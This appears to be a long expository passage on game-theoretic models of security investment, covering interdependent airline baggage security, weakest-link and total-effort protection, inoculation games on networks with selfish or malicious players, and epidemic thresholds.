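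An algorithm can also find every equilibrium when each player is equally dangerous to all the others, even if some players are more dangerous than others. Let $\delta_j$ be the probability that player $j$ passes a failure to any given other player, and let $E$ be the probability that a protected player escapes every failure from the unprotected ones. In equilibrium, a player invests only if $c_i/(p_iL_i)$ is at most $E$. A player stays unprotected only if $(1-\delta_i)\,c_i/(p_iL_i)$ is at least $E$, where the factor $1-\delta_i$ appears because a player can't pass a failure to itself. The algorithm sorts players by these two ratios and tests only the combinations that fit both orders. With 122 players there are at most 7,626 separate groups of equilibria, including those in which some players choose at random.

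This shortcut fails when players endanger some partners and not others. Kearns and Ortiz prove that when some players' choices are fixed, deciding whether any equilibrium is consistent with them is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. This holds even if each player can harm at most three others, all with the same probability. Chan and Ortiz extend the result to their games with complements, substitutes or both.

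Cremeans notes that finding the smallest tipping set is similarly hard in general, though a proposed set is easy to test by committing its members to investing and checking who follows. He also examines Heal and Kunreuther's simplifying assumption that the effect of one player's investment on another doesn't depend on what the rest do. He proves that this holds in the airline game only if each player faces danger from at most one other. The assumption fails in the three-player example, where player 2's investment raises player 3's threshold by 3.5 if player 1 is unprotected and by 5 if player 1 is protected.

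When the assumption holds, and everyone investing and no one investing are both equilibria, the smallest tipping set is easy to find. In a diagram with an arrow to each player from the one that endangers it, following the arrows backwards always leads to a loop, and one player from each loop is enough to tip everyone. For the general case, Cremeans developed an approximate method that identified key players well but had trouble with cascades.

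The airline data didn't fit the special case that Kearns and Ortiz could solve exactly, so they used simulation. Without intervention, the busiest carriers ended up not investing. When Kearns and Ortiz fixed the three largest at full investment, all the others moved to full investment too, whatever level they started from. Some did so late, including the fifth largest, which had settled on not investing and switched only after several larger and smaller carriers had invested.

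Kearns's *Economics, Computer Science, and Policy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2005) reports further simulations with the same data, this time starting every carrier at zero investment. Without subsidies, 22 of the 122 carriers never invested. Holding the two largest at full investment led all the others to invest. Holding only the largest at full investment led some others to invest, including the third largest, but most of the big carriers still didn't.

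Subsidising all 120 carriers other than the two largest also failed, because bags moving between those two were enough to keep both from investing. In this model, any set of carriers that can tip the whole industry must therefore include at least one of them, so subsidising two carriers can achieve more than subsidising 120.

That result depends on the scale of the transfer risk as well as its pattern. With Kearns and Ortiz's values, a carrier refuses to invest only if its indirect risk is above 10%. Each of the two largest carriers must therefore pose a risk of more than 10% to the other, and the size of that risk depends on how the modellers converted passenger transfers into probabilities. The reservation data show that a few large carriers handle most transfers, which makes them the natural candidates for a tipping set, but not whether the industry was near a tipping point. Issues in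 Science and Technology describes the case as "compelling but greatly oversimplified evidence".

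## Shared protection: weakest link, best shot and total effort

In the airline game, every player has its own aircraft to lose, and failures pass from one player to another. In other cases the players protect one thing together. Farmers behind the same sea dyke either all stay dry or all get flooded, so what matters is how their separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways of combining them in 1983, and Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, later applied the same three to computer systems:

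- **Weakest link:** only the lowest effort counts. A dyke is as good as its lowest stretch. A company network that lets any employee log in from home is about as safe as the most careless employee's password.
- **Best shot:** only the highest effort counts. If several offices each keep a copy of the same records, the records survive as long as the best-kept copy does.
- **Total effort:** the sum counts. When several firms rely on the same open-source software and search it for bugs, each benefits from the bugs that the others find.

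Varian notes that real systems often mix the three. In all three, security is what Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) call a non-excludable public good in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, meaning that nobody can stop players who didn't contribute from benefiting.

The same example applies to the weakest-link, best-shot and total-effort cases. A failure costs each of $n$ players 10, and effort costs 1 per unit. The probability of failure is $e^{-X}$, where $X$ is the combined effort, so failure is certain if no one makes any effort.

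### Total effort

Each player minimises $10e^{-X} + x_i$, where $X$ is now the sum of all the efforts. Extra effort saves the player $10e^{-X}$ per unit and costs 1 per unit, so players add effort until $10e^{-X} = 1$, or $X = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$. At that point the probability of failure is 10%. This total doesn't depend on the number of players, because each one counts only its own loss.

Any split of the 2.30 among identical players is an equilibrium, so only the total is unique. The optimal total minimises $10n\,e^{-X} + X$, which includes everyone's losses, so $X = \ln(10n)$.

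| Players | Effort in equilibrium | Optimal effort | Failure probability: equilibrium, optimum | Total cost: equilibrium, optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 10%, 5% | 4.3, 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.30 | 3.91 | 10%, 2% | 7.3, 4.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 6.91 | 10%, 0.1% | 102, 7.9 | 12.9 |

A hundred players could cut their combined losses from 100 to 1 by spending another 4.6 in total. No player spends more, because the first extra unit would save the player who bought it less than it cost.

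Efforts here are perfect substitutes, so tipping is impossible. If a regulator paid one player to supply one unit, the others would cut back by one unit in total and the system would be no safer. The regulator would have to pay for more than 2.30 units to make the system safer.

Varian's first result is that when players differ, the one with the highest benefit-cost ratio supplies all the effort and everyone else free-rides. A player's benefit-cost ratio is its loss from a failure divided by its cost per unit of effort. Suppose player A loses 20 from a failure and pays 1 per unit of effort, while player B loses 5 and pays 0.5. Their ratios are 20 and 10, so A wants a total effort of $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$ and B wants only 2.30. If B supplied 2.30, A would add 0.70, B would cut back by the same amount, and this would continue until A supplied all the effort.

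The total cost is then 4.25. If B, whose effort is cheaper, had supplied the same 3.00, the total cost would have been 2.75. At the optimum, B supplies 3.91 and the total cost is 2.46. Most of the waste in this example therefore comes from the wrong player supplying the effort, not from too little effort.

The outcome also depends on who moves first. If A moves first and visibly does nothing, B will supply 2.30, leaving A with an expected loss of 2, compared with a cost of 4 if A did everything itself. Varian shows that letting players move in turn never makes a total-effort system more reliable, and advises that the player with the lower ratio should go first if the aim is the highest security. But the most secure order does not always have the lowest total cost. When A goes first in this example, the probability of failure is 10% instead of 5%, yet the total cost falls from 4.25 to 3.65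 because B does the work and its effort costs less.

### Weakest link

If only the lowest effort counts, a player gains nothing by exceeding the lowest effort among the others, so it will match that effort up to its own limit of 2.30. Every common effort level from 0 to 2.30 is therefore an equilibrium.

The optimum for identical players is also 2.30, whatever their number. Raising the lowest effort by a unit requires all $n$ players to invest more and benefits all $n$, so the $n$ cancels out. In the best equilibrium, each player bears a cost of 3.30, the lowest possible. In the worst, nobody invests and each player loses 10, so the price of anarchy is about 3 for any number of players. There is no free-riding, because a player that cuts back lowers its own protection along with everyone else's.

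Varian thinks the best equilibrium is the likely one, since every player prefers it. He also shows that it is the only equilibrium if players move in turn and can see what earlier players did, an argument he credits to Hirshleifer. Expecting the best equilibrium is reasonable for a few neighbours with a dyke, but it depends on the players being sure that the others will do their part. If each of 100 players has a 1% chance of neglecting its protection completely, the other 99 all do their part only 37% of the time, and otherwise a player's own effort is useless. The most that anyone will invest then falls from 2.30 to 1.31, and with more than 230 players, nobody will invest.

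Tipping doesn't help much here either, even though efforts are complements. If two players are investing nothing, neither gains by investing alone, however much the others invest. The smallest critical coalition therefore contains every player but one.

When players differ, the one with the lowest benefit-cost ratio sets everyone's effort. Suppose nine players pay 1 per unit of effort and a tenth pays 5. The tenth will go no higher than $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the others won't either, and the system fails half the time. The optimal effort depends on the average cost, which is 1.4. It is 1.97, and it lowers the failure probability to 14%. Moving to the optimum would save the nine players 20.9 in total and cost the tenth 2.8, so they could easily afford to compensate it.

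Varian draws a general conclusion about size from this. If players' costs vary at random, a larger group is more likely to include somebody with very low costs and somebody with very high costs. Total-effort systems therefore become more reliable as they grow, and weakest-link systems become less reliable. (The liability rules that restore the optimum differ between the two as well.)

A weakest-link system differs from the weakest-target game that Laszka and colleagues describe, in which attackers strike only the least-protected player.

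### Best shot

If only the highest effort counts, a second investor wastes its money unless it invests more than the first. In equilibrium among identical players, one invests 2.30 and the rest invest nothing. Each of the others has an expected loss of 1 and would have to spend 2.30 to match the existing protection. The combined cost is 7.3 for five players and 102 for a hundred, the same as under total effort, and the optima are also the same. Players can't share the investment, though, so there are $n$ equilibria of this kind, one for each player who might make it.

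Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort and says that the player with the highest benefit-cost ratio will "obviously" contribute. That is not generally true. In the example of players A and B, suppose B invests 2.30. A would add to this under total effort, but under best shot A would have to replace it, which would raise A's own cost from 2 to 4, so A invests nothing. B investing alone is therefore also an equilibrium, and the system fails twice as often as it would if A invested instead.

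Worse, the players may fail to agree on who does it. Suppose that a safeguard costs 1 and always works, and that one is enough. Each player would prefer that someone else buy it. If they cannot coordinate, then in the symmetric equilibrium each player goes without it with probability $r$, where $10r^{\,n-1} = 1$. Adding players makes the system less safe, because the probability that nobody buys the safeguard rises from 1% with two players to 7.7% with ten and 9.8% with a hundred.

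Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, reaches a similar conclusion about organisations that assign two or more people to a key operation that any one of them could do alone. Free-riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable.

### Unequal influence

So far everyone's effort has counted equally for everyone. If customers reuse their passwords, however, an online shop's security depends partly on how well other shops guard theirs, and more on the shops with which it shares many customers. Miura-Ko and colleagues applied what they call a linear influence model to cases like this in 2008. Player $i$'s protection is a weighted sum,

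$$x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\,x_j ,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the value to player $i$ of a unit of $j$'s effort, compared with a unit of its own. The player raises $x_i$ until the sum reaches a target, which is 2.30 in our example, and invests nothing if the others already supply that much. Total effort is the case in which every weight is 1.

The equilibrium is unique if, for each player, the weights on the other players add up to less than 1, so that its own effort matters more than theirs combined. To see why, suppose there were two equilibria, and look at the player whose effort differs most between them, by an amount $d$. No other player's effort differs by more than $d$, so what this player receives from the others differs by less than $d$. Its best choice of effort then also differs by less than $d$, which is a contradiction.

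The condition is sufficient for a unique equilibrium but not necessary. If a hundred players all have weights of 0.1 on each other, each player's weights add up to 9.9, but there is still only one equilibrium. Each player invests 0.21 and receives 2.09 in protection from the others. The ratio of protection received to own effort, which measures free-riding, is 9.9 here and would be 0.4 with five players.

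When influence is uneven, a game can have more than one equilibrium, with very different total costs. Naghizadeh and Liu consider a star network, in which the central player affects all the others, while each outer player affects only itself and the centre. With our numbers and five players, there are two equilibria. In one, the centre invests 2.30 and the outer players invest nothing, at a total cost of 7.3. In the other, each outer player invests 2.30 and the centre invests nothing, at a total cost of 13.2. With a hundred players, the costs are 102 and 327. At the optimum, only the centre invests, and the total cost is 4.9 with five players and 7.9 with a hundred.

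Jiang, Anantharam and Walrand asked how bad such equilibria can get. Their effective-investment model, published in 2011, also uses weighted sums, with effort measured in money. It allows each player's losses to fall with protection in any way that has diminishing returns. They prove that

$$\text{price of anarchy} \;\le\; \max_k \Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq k} w_{jk}\Big).$$

Each player's total is the value of a unit of its spending, summed over all players. The unit counts as 1 for the player who spends it, and for each other player it counts as its value relative to a unit of that other player's own spending. The bound is the highest total for any player.

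At equilibrium, no player can save more than 1 by spending another 1 on its own protection. An extra unit from player $k$ can therefore save player $j$ at most $w_{jk}$, and all the players together at most the sum in the brackets. With diminishing returns, later units save no more than the first. The optimum can therefore improve on the equilibrium by at most its spending times this maximum saving per unit, which limits the ratio of the two costs.

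Under total effort the bound is $n$. The worked example stays far below it, at 1.5 for five players and 12.9 for a hundred, but other loss functions come close. Suppose that each of a hundred players stands to lose 0.99, and that losses fall in proportion to total investment, reaching zero at one unit. Nobody invests, because a unit costs 1 and saves its buyer only 0.99. The players therefore lose 99 in total, when spending 1 would have prevented the loss.

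The formula includes only the weights, not the losses. Technology that lowers risk further for the same money therefore leaves the bound unchanged, as Jiang and his co-authors point out, but it can still cut costs. If effort became twice as effective in the total-effort example, so that the probability of failure was $e^{-2X}$, the equilibrium cost for a hundred players would fall from 102 to 51.5. The optimum would also fall, from 7.9 to 4.3, so the price of anarchy would drop only from 12.9 to 12.0. Better incentives could bring the equilibrium cost down to 7.9 with existing technology, whereas doing so through technology alone would require effort to become about 13 times as effective.

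### Planning for the worst

An equilibrium assumes that players count on each other's efforts. A more cautious player might choose whatever gives the best result in the worst case, a rule known as maximin. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) compare the two approaches in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, including in a two-player security game.

Each player chooses the probability $x_i$, from 0 to 1, that its own safeguard works. The safeguards work independently and either one is enough, so the system fails with probability $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$. Protection is worth $V$ to each player, and a safeguard costs $\tfrac{c}{2}x_i^2$, so reliability gets more expensive as it improves. (This is the total-effort game in another form. If we measure effort as $-\ln(1-x_i)$, the probability of failure is again $e^{-X}$, but the cost is different.)

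A cautious player assumes the worst case, in which the other does nothing, and so chooses $x = V/c$, or 1 if $V$ exceeds $c$. In equilibrium each player relies partly on the other and, when $V$ is below $c$, chooses only $V/(V+c)$. When $V$ is above $c$, there are two further equilibria, in which one player provides perfect protection and the other provides none.

With $V = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, cautious players choose 0.5 each and the system works 75% of the time, compared with a third each and 56% in equilibrium. After costs, each cautious player gets 0.25 and each equilibrium player gets 0.22. At these values, caution produces the best possible joint outcome. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that two cautious players do better than two equilibrium players whenever $V/c$ is below $(\sqrt{17}-1)/4$, about 0.78. Above that, they do worse because they duplicate too much of each other's work. At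 $V = 0.9$, they get 0.49 each, compared with 0.54 in equilibrium.

Two cautious players can therefore correct for free-riding by accident, but one alone cannot. At $V = 0.5$, a cautious player whose partner plays the equilibrium strategy gets 0.21, less than it would get by playing the equilibrium strategy too, while the partner gets 0.28. The result also depends on the costs. In our total-effort example, where each unit of investment costs the same, cautious players would each invest 2.30. Two of them would pay 4.8 in total, compared with 4.3 in equilibrium, and a hundred would pay 230 instead of 102.

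### Predicting equilibria on larger networks

With unequal weights and many players, the equilibrium usually has no simple formula. The standard method is to have each player repeatedly adjust its effort to its neighbours' efforts until nobody wants to change. To see how the equilibrium depends on each cost or link, an analyst has to rerun this process for every change. In *BRAID*, Nowrouzi, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict the equilibrium directly.

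BRAID is a graph neural network, so its calculations follow the links between players. It starts with a list of numbers for each player, based on that player's cost. In each round, it adds up signals from the player's neighbours and uses the sum to update the list. The signals depend on the weight of each link. BRAID applies the same update rule in every round to imitate players repeatedly adjusting to each other. After 12 to 20 rounds, depending on network size, it converts each list into a predicted effort.

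Nowrouzi and colleagues tested three kinds of game: a linear influence game, a game with costs that rise more steeply with effort, and a game in which neighbours' efforts substitute less well for each other. For each kind and size of network, they generated 10,000 random games, solved them by the standard method, and kept 1,500 for testing. With 3 to 200 players, the average error in the predicted efforts was below 0.5% for the first two kinds and below 2% for the third.

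Predicting how the equilibrium changes was harder. For a small change in a player's cost, BRAID's estimate of the effect was off by 2% to 7%. For a change in the weight of a link, the error was mostly 11% to 17%, and reached 31% in one version of the third game. (The paper attributes this to that version being the most curved. By its own definitions, that version is the closest of the three it tested to the linear game.)

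BRAID's advertised speed-up of up to 43 times is for three-player networks, and compares BRAID on a graphics processor with the standard method on an ordinary one. When both ran on an ordinary processor, BRAID was 34 times faster with three players but only 5.5 times faster with a hundred. BRAID also always finishes, whereas the standard method failed to settle within 5,000 rounds in 22% of the hundred-player games.

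Those failures also limit what we can conclude from the accuracy figures. When the standard method could not solve a randomly generated game, Nowrouzi and colleagues drew another in its place. Replacing a hard game removes it from the test, just as deleting it would, although they say that replacement avoids a bias towards easy games. Each network size also needed its own trained model, so the results don't show that BRAID can handle a size it wasn't trained on.

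BRAID always predicts efforts above zero, which is its most serious limit for studying free-riding. Nowrouzi and colleagues chose this because equilibria change abruptly when a player stops investing, and they report that players with almost no effort were negligible in their data. That is hard to explain given their published settings for the linear game. In a large network with links of middling strength, neighbours would supply about 0.7 units of protection, while the players with the highest costs want only 0.5. By that calculation, about three players in ten should invest nothing. In the total-effort game with unequal players, all but one invest nothing.

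## Spread from a single compromised node: inoculation games

In the airline game, a bag changes carriers once, so a failure spreads across only one link. A computer worm can keep spreading as long as it finds unprotected machines. Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy (2005) designed a game, now usually called the inoculation game, for this case.

Each of $n$ players owns one node of a network and chooses whether to protect it, for example with antivirus software, at a cost of $c$. An attack then starts at a node picked at random. If that node is protected, the attack ends. Otherwise, the virus infects it and spreads to every unprotected node it can reach through other unprotected nodes, and each player whose node is infected loses $L$.

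Protection is complete in this game, as with a perfect vaccine, and there is only one attack. In the airline game, failures can start at several players independently, a difference that Kumar, Rajaraman and colleagues point out in *Existence Theorems and Approximation Algorithms for Generalized Network Security Games*. Here nobody can suffer two failures at once, so the parameter $\alpha$ drops out. (Epidemic models allow infections to recur, and models with strategic attackers drop the random starting point.)

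### The component rule

If we delete the protected nodes from a map of the network, the unprotected ones fall into separate groups, called components. The virus can reach every node in the component where it starts and none outside it. A player in a component of $k$ nodes therefore suffers an infection with probability $k/n$ and has an expected loss of $Lk/n$. Protection is worth buying if it costs less than this, which means

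$$k > \frac{cn}{L}.$$

If there are $n = 100$ computers, infection causes a loss of $L = 1{,}000$ and protection costs $c = 200$, players will tolerate an unprotected component of up to $cn/L = 20$ computers. In equilibrium, no unprotected component is larger than $cn/L$, and any protected node would be in a component of at least that size if it lost its protection.

An attack hits a component of $k$ nodes with probability $k/n$ and then costs its members $kL$ in total. If $m$ players buy protection and the components have sizes $k_1, k_2, \dots$, the total cost is

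$$cm + \frac{L}{n}\left(k_1^2 + k_2^2 + \dots\right).$$

A component's expected losses grow with the square of its size, so splitting a component of 20 nodes into two of 10 halves them. The best nodes to protect are therefore those whose protection breaks large components into many pieces.

### Why the centre of a star stays unprotected

In a star of 100 nodes, one central node is linked to each of the other 99. Suppose $c = L = 1$. If nobody buys protection, the virus always reaches all 100 nodes, and the total cost is 100. If only the centre has protection, the virus can't spread between outer nodes. The protection costs 1, and the attack has a 99% chance of infecting one outer node, so the expected total cost is 1.99.

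The player at the centre gains nothing by buying protection, because it costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1. But that protection would cut the expected loss of each of the other 99 players from 1 to 0.01, saving them about 98 in total.

If $c = L$, that player is indifferent, so protecting only the centre is also an equilibrium. If $c$ is higher, the only equilibrium is for nobody to buy protection.

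Lowering the price of protection doesn't remove the problem either. At $c = 0.5$, players tolerate a component of 50 nodes. If 50 outer nodes have protection, the centre and the other 49 form a component of that size, and no player gains by switching. The total cost is 50, compared with 1.49 if only the centre has protection. Halving the price of protection therefore reduces the price of anarchy only from 50 to 34.

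Each of the $n$ players can always buy protection at price $c$ or take the loss $L$, so no equilibrium can cost more than $n$ times the smaller of $c$ and $L$. *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs* (DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman, 2023) proves that the star network has an equilibrium with this maximum cost, whatever the price of protection. Lowering that price by a fixed proportion therefore doesn't stop the price of anarchy from growing with $n$.

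In a star with $c = L$, the price of anarchy is about $n/2$. In any network, either somebody pays for protection or the attack infects at least one node, so even the best arrangement costs at least the smaller of $c$ and $L$. The price of anarchy therefore can't exceed $n$. Aspnes and his colleagues show that the worst case grows in proportion to $n$, which they call "unacceptable".

As in other games with complete protection, choices are strategic substitutes and tipping is impossible, but free-riding can be useful. If a regulator paid for the centre's protection in the half-price star, the 50 protected outer players would all drop theirs, and the total cost would fall from 50 to 1.49. The subsidy could then end, because the centre would pay for its own protection to avoid being in a component of 100.

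The shape of the network makes a large difference. The table compares three networks of 100 nodes with $c = L = 1$. In each, nobody buying protection is an equilibrium, with a total cost of 100.

| Network | Cheapest arrangement | Total cost | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Protect the centre | 1.99 | 50 |
| Ring | Protect every tenth node | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Every node linked to every other | Protect any 50 nodes | 75 | 1.3 |

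Protecting the center of the star cuts it into 99 pieces. In the ring, the number of pieces is at most the number of protected nodes, and a fully linked network never splits. DiCicco and colleagues derive a general bound from this. If no node has more than $\Delta$ links, each protected node can create at most $\Delta$ pieces, and the price of anarchy is at most of order $\sqrt{n\Delta}$. They also construct networks that reach this order, so the bound can't be improved in general.

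The price of anarchy can be low even when costs are high. In the fully linked network, selfish players do almost as well as possible, but only because even the best arrangement there costs 75.

### Equilibria are easy to reach, but the optimum is hard to find

Suppose players take turns, each switching to whichever choice has the lower expected cost at that moment. If all have the same $c$ and $L$, the process ends within $2n$ changes. A player drops protection only if the component it joins has at most $cn/L$ nodes, and others join that component later only if it stays within this limit. A player who has dropped protection therefore never takes it up again, so each player changes at most twice.

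With unequal costs, a player whose protection is expensive may join a component and make it too large for a neighbour whose protection is cheap. The neighbour may then buy protection again. Kumar and colleagues prove that the process still ends, even if the attack is more likely to start at some nodes than at others. Their proof gives an upper bound of $3^n$ changes, but in simulations with up to 10,000 nodes the number of steps grew in proportion to $n$. *The Evolutionary Price of Anarchy* (2019) studies a repeated version of the game, in which players interact locally and have no memory.

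The equilibria that players reach this way can still be far from optimal. In Kumar and colleagues' simulations, they cost about seven times as much as the optimum on two kinds of random network, one resembling wireless networks and the other the internet. That comparison probably overstates the gap, since it uses a lower bound on the optimal cost.

They used a bound because computing the optimum is impractical for large networks. A planner must choose which nodes to protect, and 100 nodes allow $2^{100}$ choices. Aspnes and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. They reduce it to sum-of-squares partition, which is the problem of removing a given number of nodes to minimize the sum of the squared sizes of the remaining components. Their approximate method repeatedly cuts the network where removing a few nodes separates large parts. The cost of the resulting solution is at most the optimum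 times a factor of order $\log^2 n$, which they later reduced to $\log^{1.5} n$.

Kumar and colleagues lowered the factor to order $\log n$. They first allow nodes to be partly protected, for example at 0.3 of full protection, which gives a linear program that a computer can solve quickly. In that solution, some pairs of nodes are more than half separated. The algorithm then looks for a low-cost set of nodes that, when fully protected, separates all those pairs completely. In their tests, the cost stayed within a roughly constant factor of the lower bound.

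### A limit on how far the virus travels

Kumar and colleagues also study a version in which the virus travels at most $d$ links from its starting point. The same limit can represent players who look at most $d$ links away when they decide whether to inoculate.

In the star with $c = L = 1$, a limit of one link removes nearly all the danger. If nobody buys protection, the virus always infects the centre, but it reaches a given outer node only if it starts there or at the centre. The total cost is 2.98, and the price of anarchy is 1.5. With a limit of two links, the virus can spread from any outer node through the centre to all the others, so the total cost is 100 again. A limit as short as two links therefore gives little protection to a network with a hub.

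With $d = 1$ and identical costs, the price of anarchy is at most $\Delta + 1$. In simulations, where players' protection costs differed, the equilibria cost at most 1.3 times the lower bound on the optimum.

An equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random always exists when $d = 1$ and when the virus can travel any distance, but not always in between. Kumar and colleagues give an example with nine nodes and $d = 2$. Six players never buy protection because it costs them too much. The other three, A, B and C, buy it only if more than seven nodes could infect them. If only A has protection, eight nodes can infect C, so C buys it too. Only seven nodes can then infect A, so A drops its protection. With only C protected, B buys protection and C drops it. With only B protected, A buys protection and B drops it, so A is again the only one protected and the cycle repeats.

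Deciding whether a network has such an equilibrium is NP-complete for any limit of two or more links. Kumar and colleagues found that players often failed to settle into an equilibrium on randomly generated networks too, so the problem isn't confined to specially built examples.

DiCicco and colleagues change how the infection spreads. The attack starts at two random nodes, and the virus infects another node only if at least two of its neighbours already have it. An outer node of a star has only one neighbour, so it is safe unless the attack starts there, and the price of anarchy no longer grows with $n$. However, when protection costs more than the loss, DiCicco and colleagues can construct other networks where two protected nodes play the role of the star's centre, and the price of anarchy again grows in proportion to $n$.

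### Players who care about their neighbours

Meier and colleagues (*On the Windfall and Price of Friendship*, 2011) study players who add their neighbours' costs, multiplied by a friendship factor $F$, to their own. At $F = 0$ players are selfish, and at $F = 1$ a neighbour's cost counts as much as their own. In the star with $c = L = 1$, any positive $F$ makes the central player buy protection.

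DiCicco and colleagues summarise the general result that some friendship is always better than none, but increasing it doesn't always help. A row of three nodes with $L = 1$ and $c = 1.2$ shows why.

- At $F = 0$, nobody buys protection, because it costs more than the loss. The total cost is 3.
- At $F = 0.3$, the middle player buys protection for the sake of the other two. This is the only equilibrium without random choices, and the total is 1.87.
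- At $F = 0.8$, there is also an equilibrium in which one of the end players buys protection instead, at a total cost of 2.53. That player does so to lower the middle player's risk. The middle player now has less reason to act and stays unprotected.

Players count only their immediate neighbours as friends, so the end player ignores the node at the far end, which would have benefited more from the middle player's protection. DiCicco and colleagues note that in a version where players care about everyone's costs, the total cost falls as they care more.

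### Players who lie about their protection

In *When Selfish Meets Evil*, Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer add malicious players to the inoculation game. These players falsely claim to have protection and want the others to lose as much as possible. The price of malice is the honest players' total cost in the worst equilibrium with malicious players, divided by the total cost in the worst equilibrium without them.

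In a grid of 1,000 nodes with 100 rows and 10 columns, where $c = 1$ and $L = 10$, players tolerate a component of 100 nodes, so protecting every second column is an equilibrium. The protected players pay 500 in total, and the others have total expected losses of 500.

Suppose that one player in a protected column is lying. If that column separates two unprotected ones, the virus can now cross between them, and they form a component of 201 nodes. The honest players' total cost rises to 1,201. With four liars, one in each column that separates two unprotected ones, it rises to 3,016, triple what it would be with no liars, although fewer than one player in 200 is lying.

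The damage grows faster than the number of liars because they join components together, and the cost of a component grows with the square of its size. Moscibroda and colleagues prove that if honest players don't suspect anything, $b$ liars among $s$ honest players on a grid produce a price of malice of order

$$1 + \frac{b^2}{L} + \frac{b^3}{sL}.$$

This holds until there are enough liars to join all the unprotected columns, after which the price of malice is of order $L$. (Their proof treats infection as certain for every unprotected node at that point. In the example, the probability is about a half, because an attack that starts at a protected node goes nowhere. This doesn't affect the order of growth.)

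The result changes if players know how many liars there are but not where they are, and plan for the worst. A player in an unprotected column of the grid may have accepted being in a component of 100. If one liar could increase that to 201, the player's worst-case expected loss is 2.01, and protection, which costs 1, becomes worth buying. Moscibroda and colleagues suggest that fear could therefore lower the total cost. They call this gain the Fear Factor and prove that it can't exceed $48/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 27.

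Comparing the costs directly gives a much lower limit on how much fear can help. With $c = 1$, no equilibrium without liars costs more than $n$, and Moscibroda and colleagues show that the worst equilibrium with fearful players costs at least half the number of honest players. So when there are few liars, fear can't cut the total cost by much more than half. Both limits are upper bounds, so neither proves that fear helps on the grid at all.

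Fear of liars can lower the total cost in the half-price star. The star's worst equilibrium has an unprotected component of 50 nodes and a total cost of 50. If players plan for 25 liars, they will accept an unprotected component of at most 25 apparent nodes, because it could really contain 50. The other 75 players buy protection, and if there are no liars, the total cost falls to 43.75. If there are 25 liars in the positions the others fear, each honest player bears a cost of 0.5, the same as before, so the gain comes from overestimating the number of liars.

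Fear also eliminates the best equilibrium in the star. Protecting only the centre gives a total cost of 1.49, but this depends on everyone trusting the player at the centre. Players who fear even one liar know it could be the centre, so at least 50 of the outer players buy protection as well, which raises the total cost to about 26.

Malicious players can also prevent the others from settling. In a long chain, for example, protected nodes may be spaced so that each component between them is one node short of the limit. If a malicious player announces that it has dropped its protection, two components merge and a neighbour buys protection. If the malicious player then announces that it is protected again, the neighbour drops its own protection, and the cycle can repeat for ever. Moscibroda and colleagues show that one malicious player can't do this in a fully linked network, but two always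 can.

*Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) studies a related game in which the network's links can also be chosen. A suitable design can eliminate the whole loss that comes from letting players choose their own protection, even when some nodes are malicious.

### A mediator who recommends choices

A mediator can privately advise each player whether to buy protection but can't force anyone to buy it. The mediator picks an arrangement at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player only what that player should do. If nobody gains by ignoring the advice, the result is called a correlated equilibrium. Laszka and colleagues report that Díaz and colleagues used the inoculation game in 2009 to study whether such advice can lower the total cost.

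In a row of five nodes where infection causes a loss of $L = 100$ and protection costs $c = 65$, the best arrangement protects nodes 2 and 4, at a total cost of 190. It isn't an equilibrium, because without protection the player at node 2 would be in an unprotected component of three nodes and have an expected loss of 60, which is less than the 65 that protection costs. The best equilibrium without random choices protects only node 3 and costs 225, which is 35 more than the best arrangement.

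Suppose the mediator recommends protecting both 2 and 4 with probability 75%, only 2 with probability 12.5%, and only 4 with probability 12.5%. When the player at node 2 is told to protect, there is a one-in-seven chance that node 4 has no protection. In that case, ignoring the advice would leave all five nodes connected and make a loss of 100 certain. Across both cases, the expected loss from ignoring the advice is 65.7, slightly more than the price of protection, so the player obeys. Players advised to go without protection have no reason to disobey either. The average total cost is 208.75.

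The advice works because the player at node 2 doesn't know what node 4 will do. Similarly, fear of liars makes players buy protection they would otherwise skip. *Security in network games* (Rustagi, 2010) presents a technique that achieves this "windfall of malice" without any malicious players, and shows that it has limits in congestion games. But advice is useless if protection costs more than the loss, because no player would follow a recommendation to buy it.

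Players can also share the cost of protection. Collins (2011) shows in *Cost Sharing in the Aspnes Inoculation Model* that this can improve the best equilibrium by a factor of order $\sqrt{n}$. In the row of five, if node 4 is protected, the player at node 2 will pay up to 60 for protection, 5 less than the price. Protecting node 2 saves the player at node 1 an expected 40, so that player gains by paying the remaining 5. If the player at node 5 does the same for node 4, the best arrangement becomes an equilibrium, at a total cost of 190.

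## Persistent infection: epidemic games and the shape of the network

In the inoculation game, the virus strikes once, and a protected node is safe for good. But many real infections come back. A cleaned computer can catch the same worm from a colleague's machine the next day, so protection often means faster recovery rather than immunity. Epidemiologists model this with the SIS process, in which a susceptible node becomes infected, recovers, and becomes susceptible again.

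An infected node passes the infection along each of its links at rate $\beta$, and node $i$ recovers at its cure rate $\delta_i$. If $v_i$ is the probability that node $i$ is infected, it changes over time according to

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \beta\,(1-v_i)\sum_{j} v_j \;-\; \delta_i v_i ,$$

where the sum runs over the node's neighbours. The first term is new infection, which requires node $i$ to be healthy and a neighbour to be infected. The second is recovery. The equation is an approximation, because it treats neighbours' states as independent, although an infected node is more likely than others to have infected neighbours. In the long run each $v_i$ settles at the share of time that the node spends infected.

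### The epidemic threshold

If all nodes have the same cure rate $\delta$, the infection dies out when $\beta/\delta$ is below $1/\lambda$. $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair.

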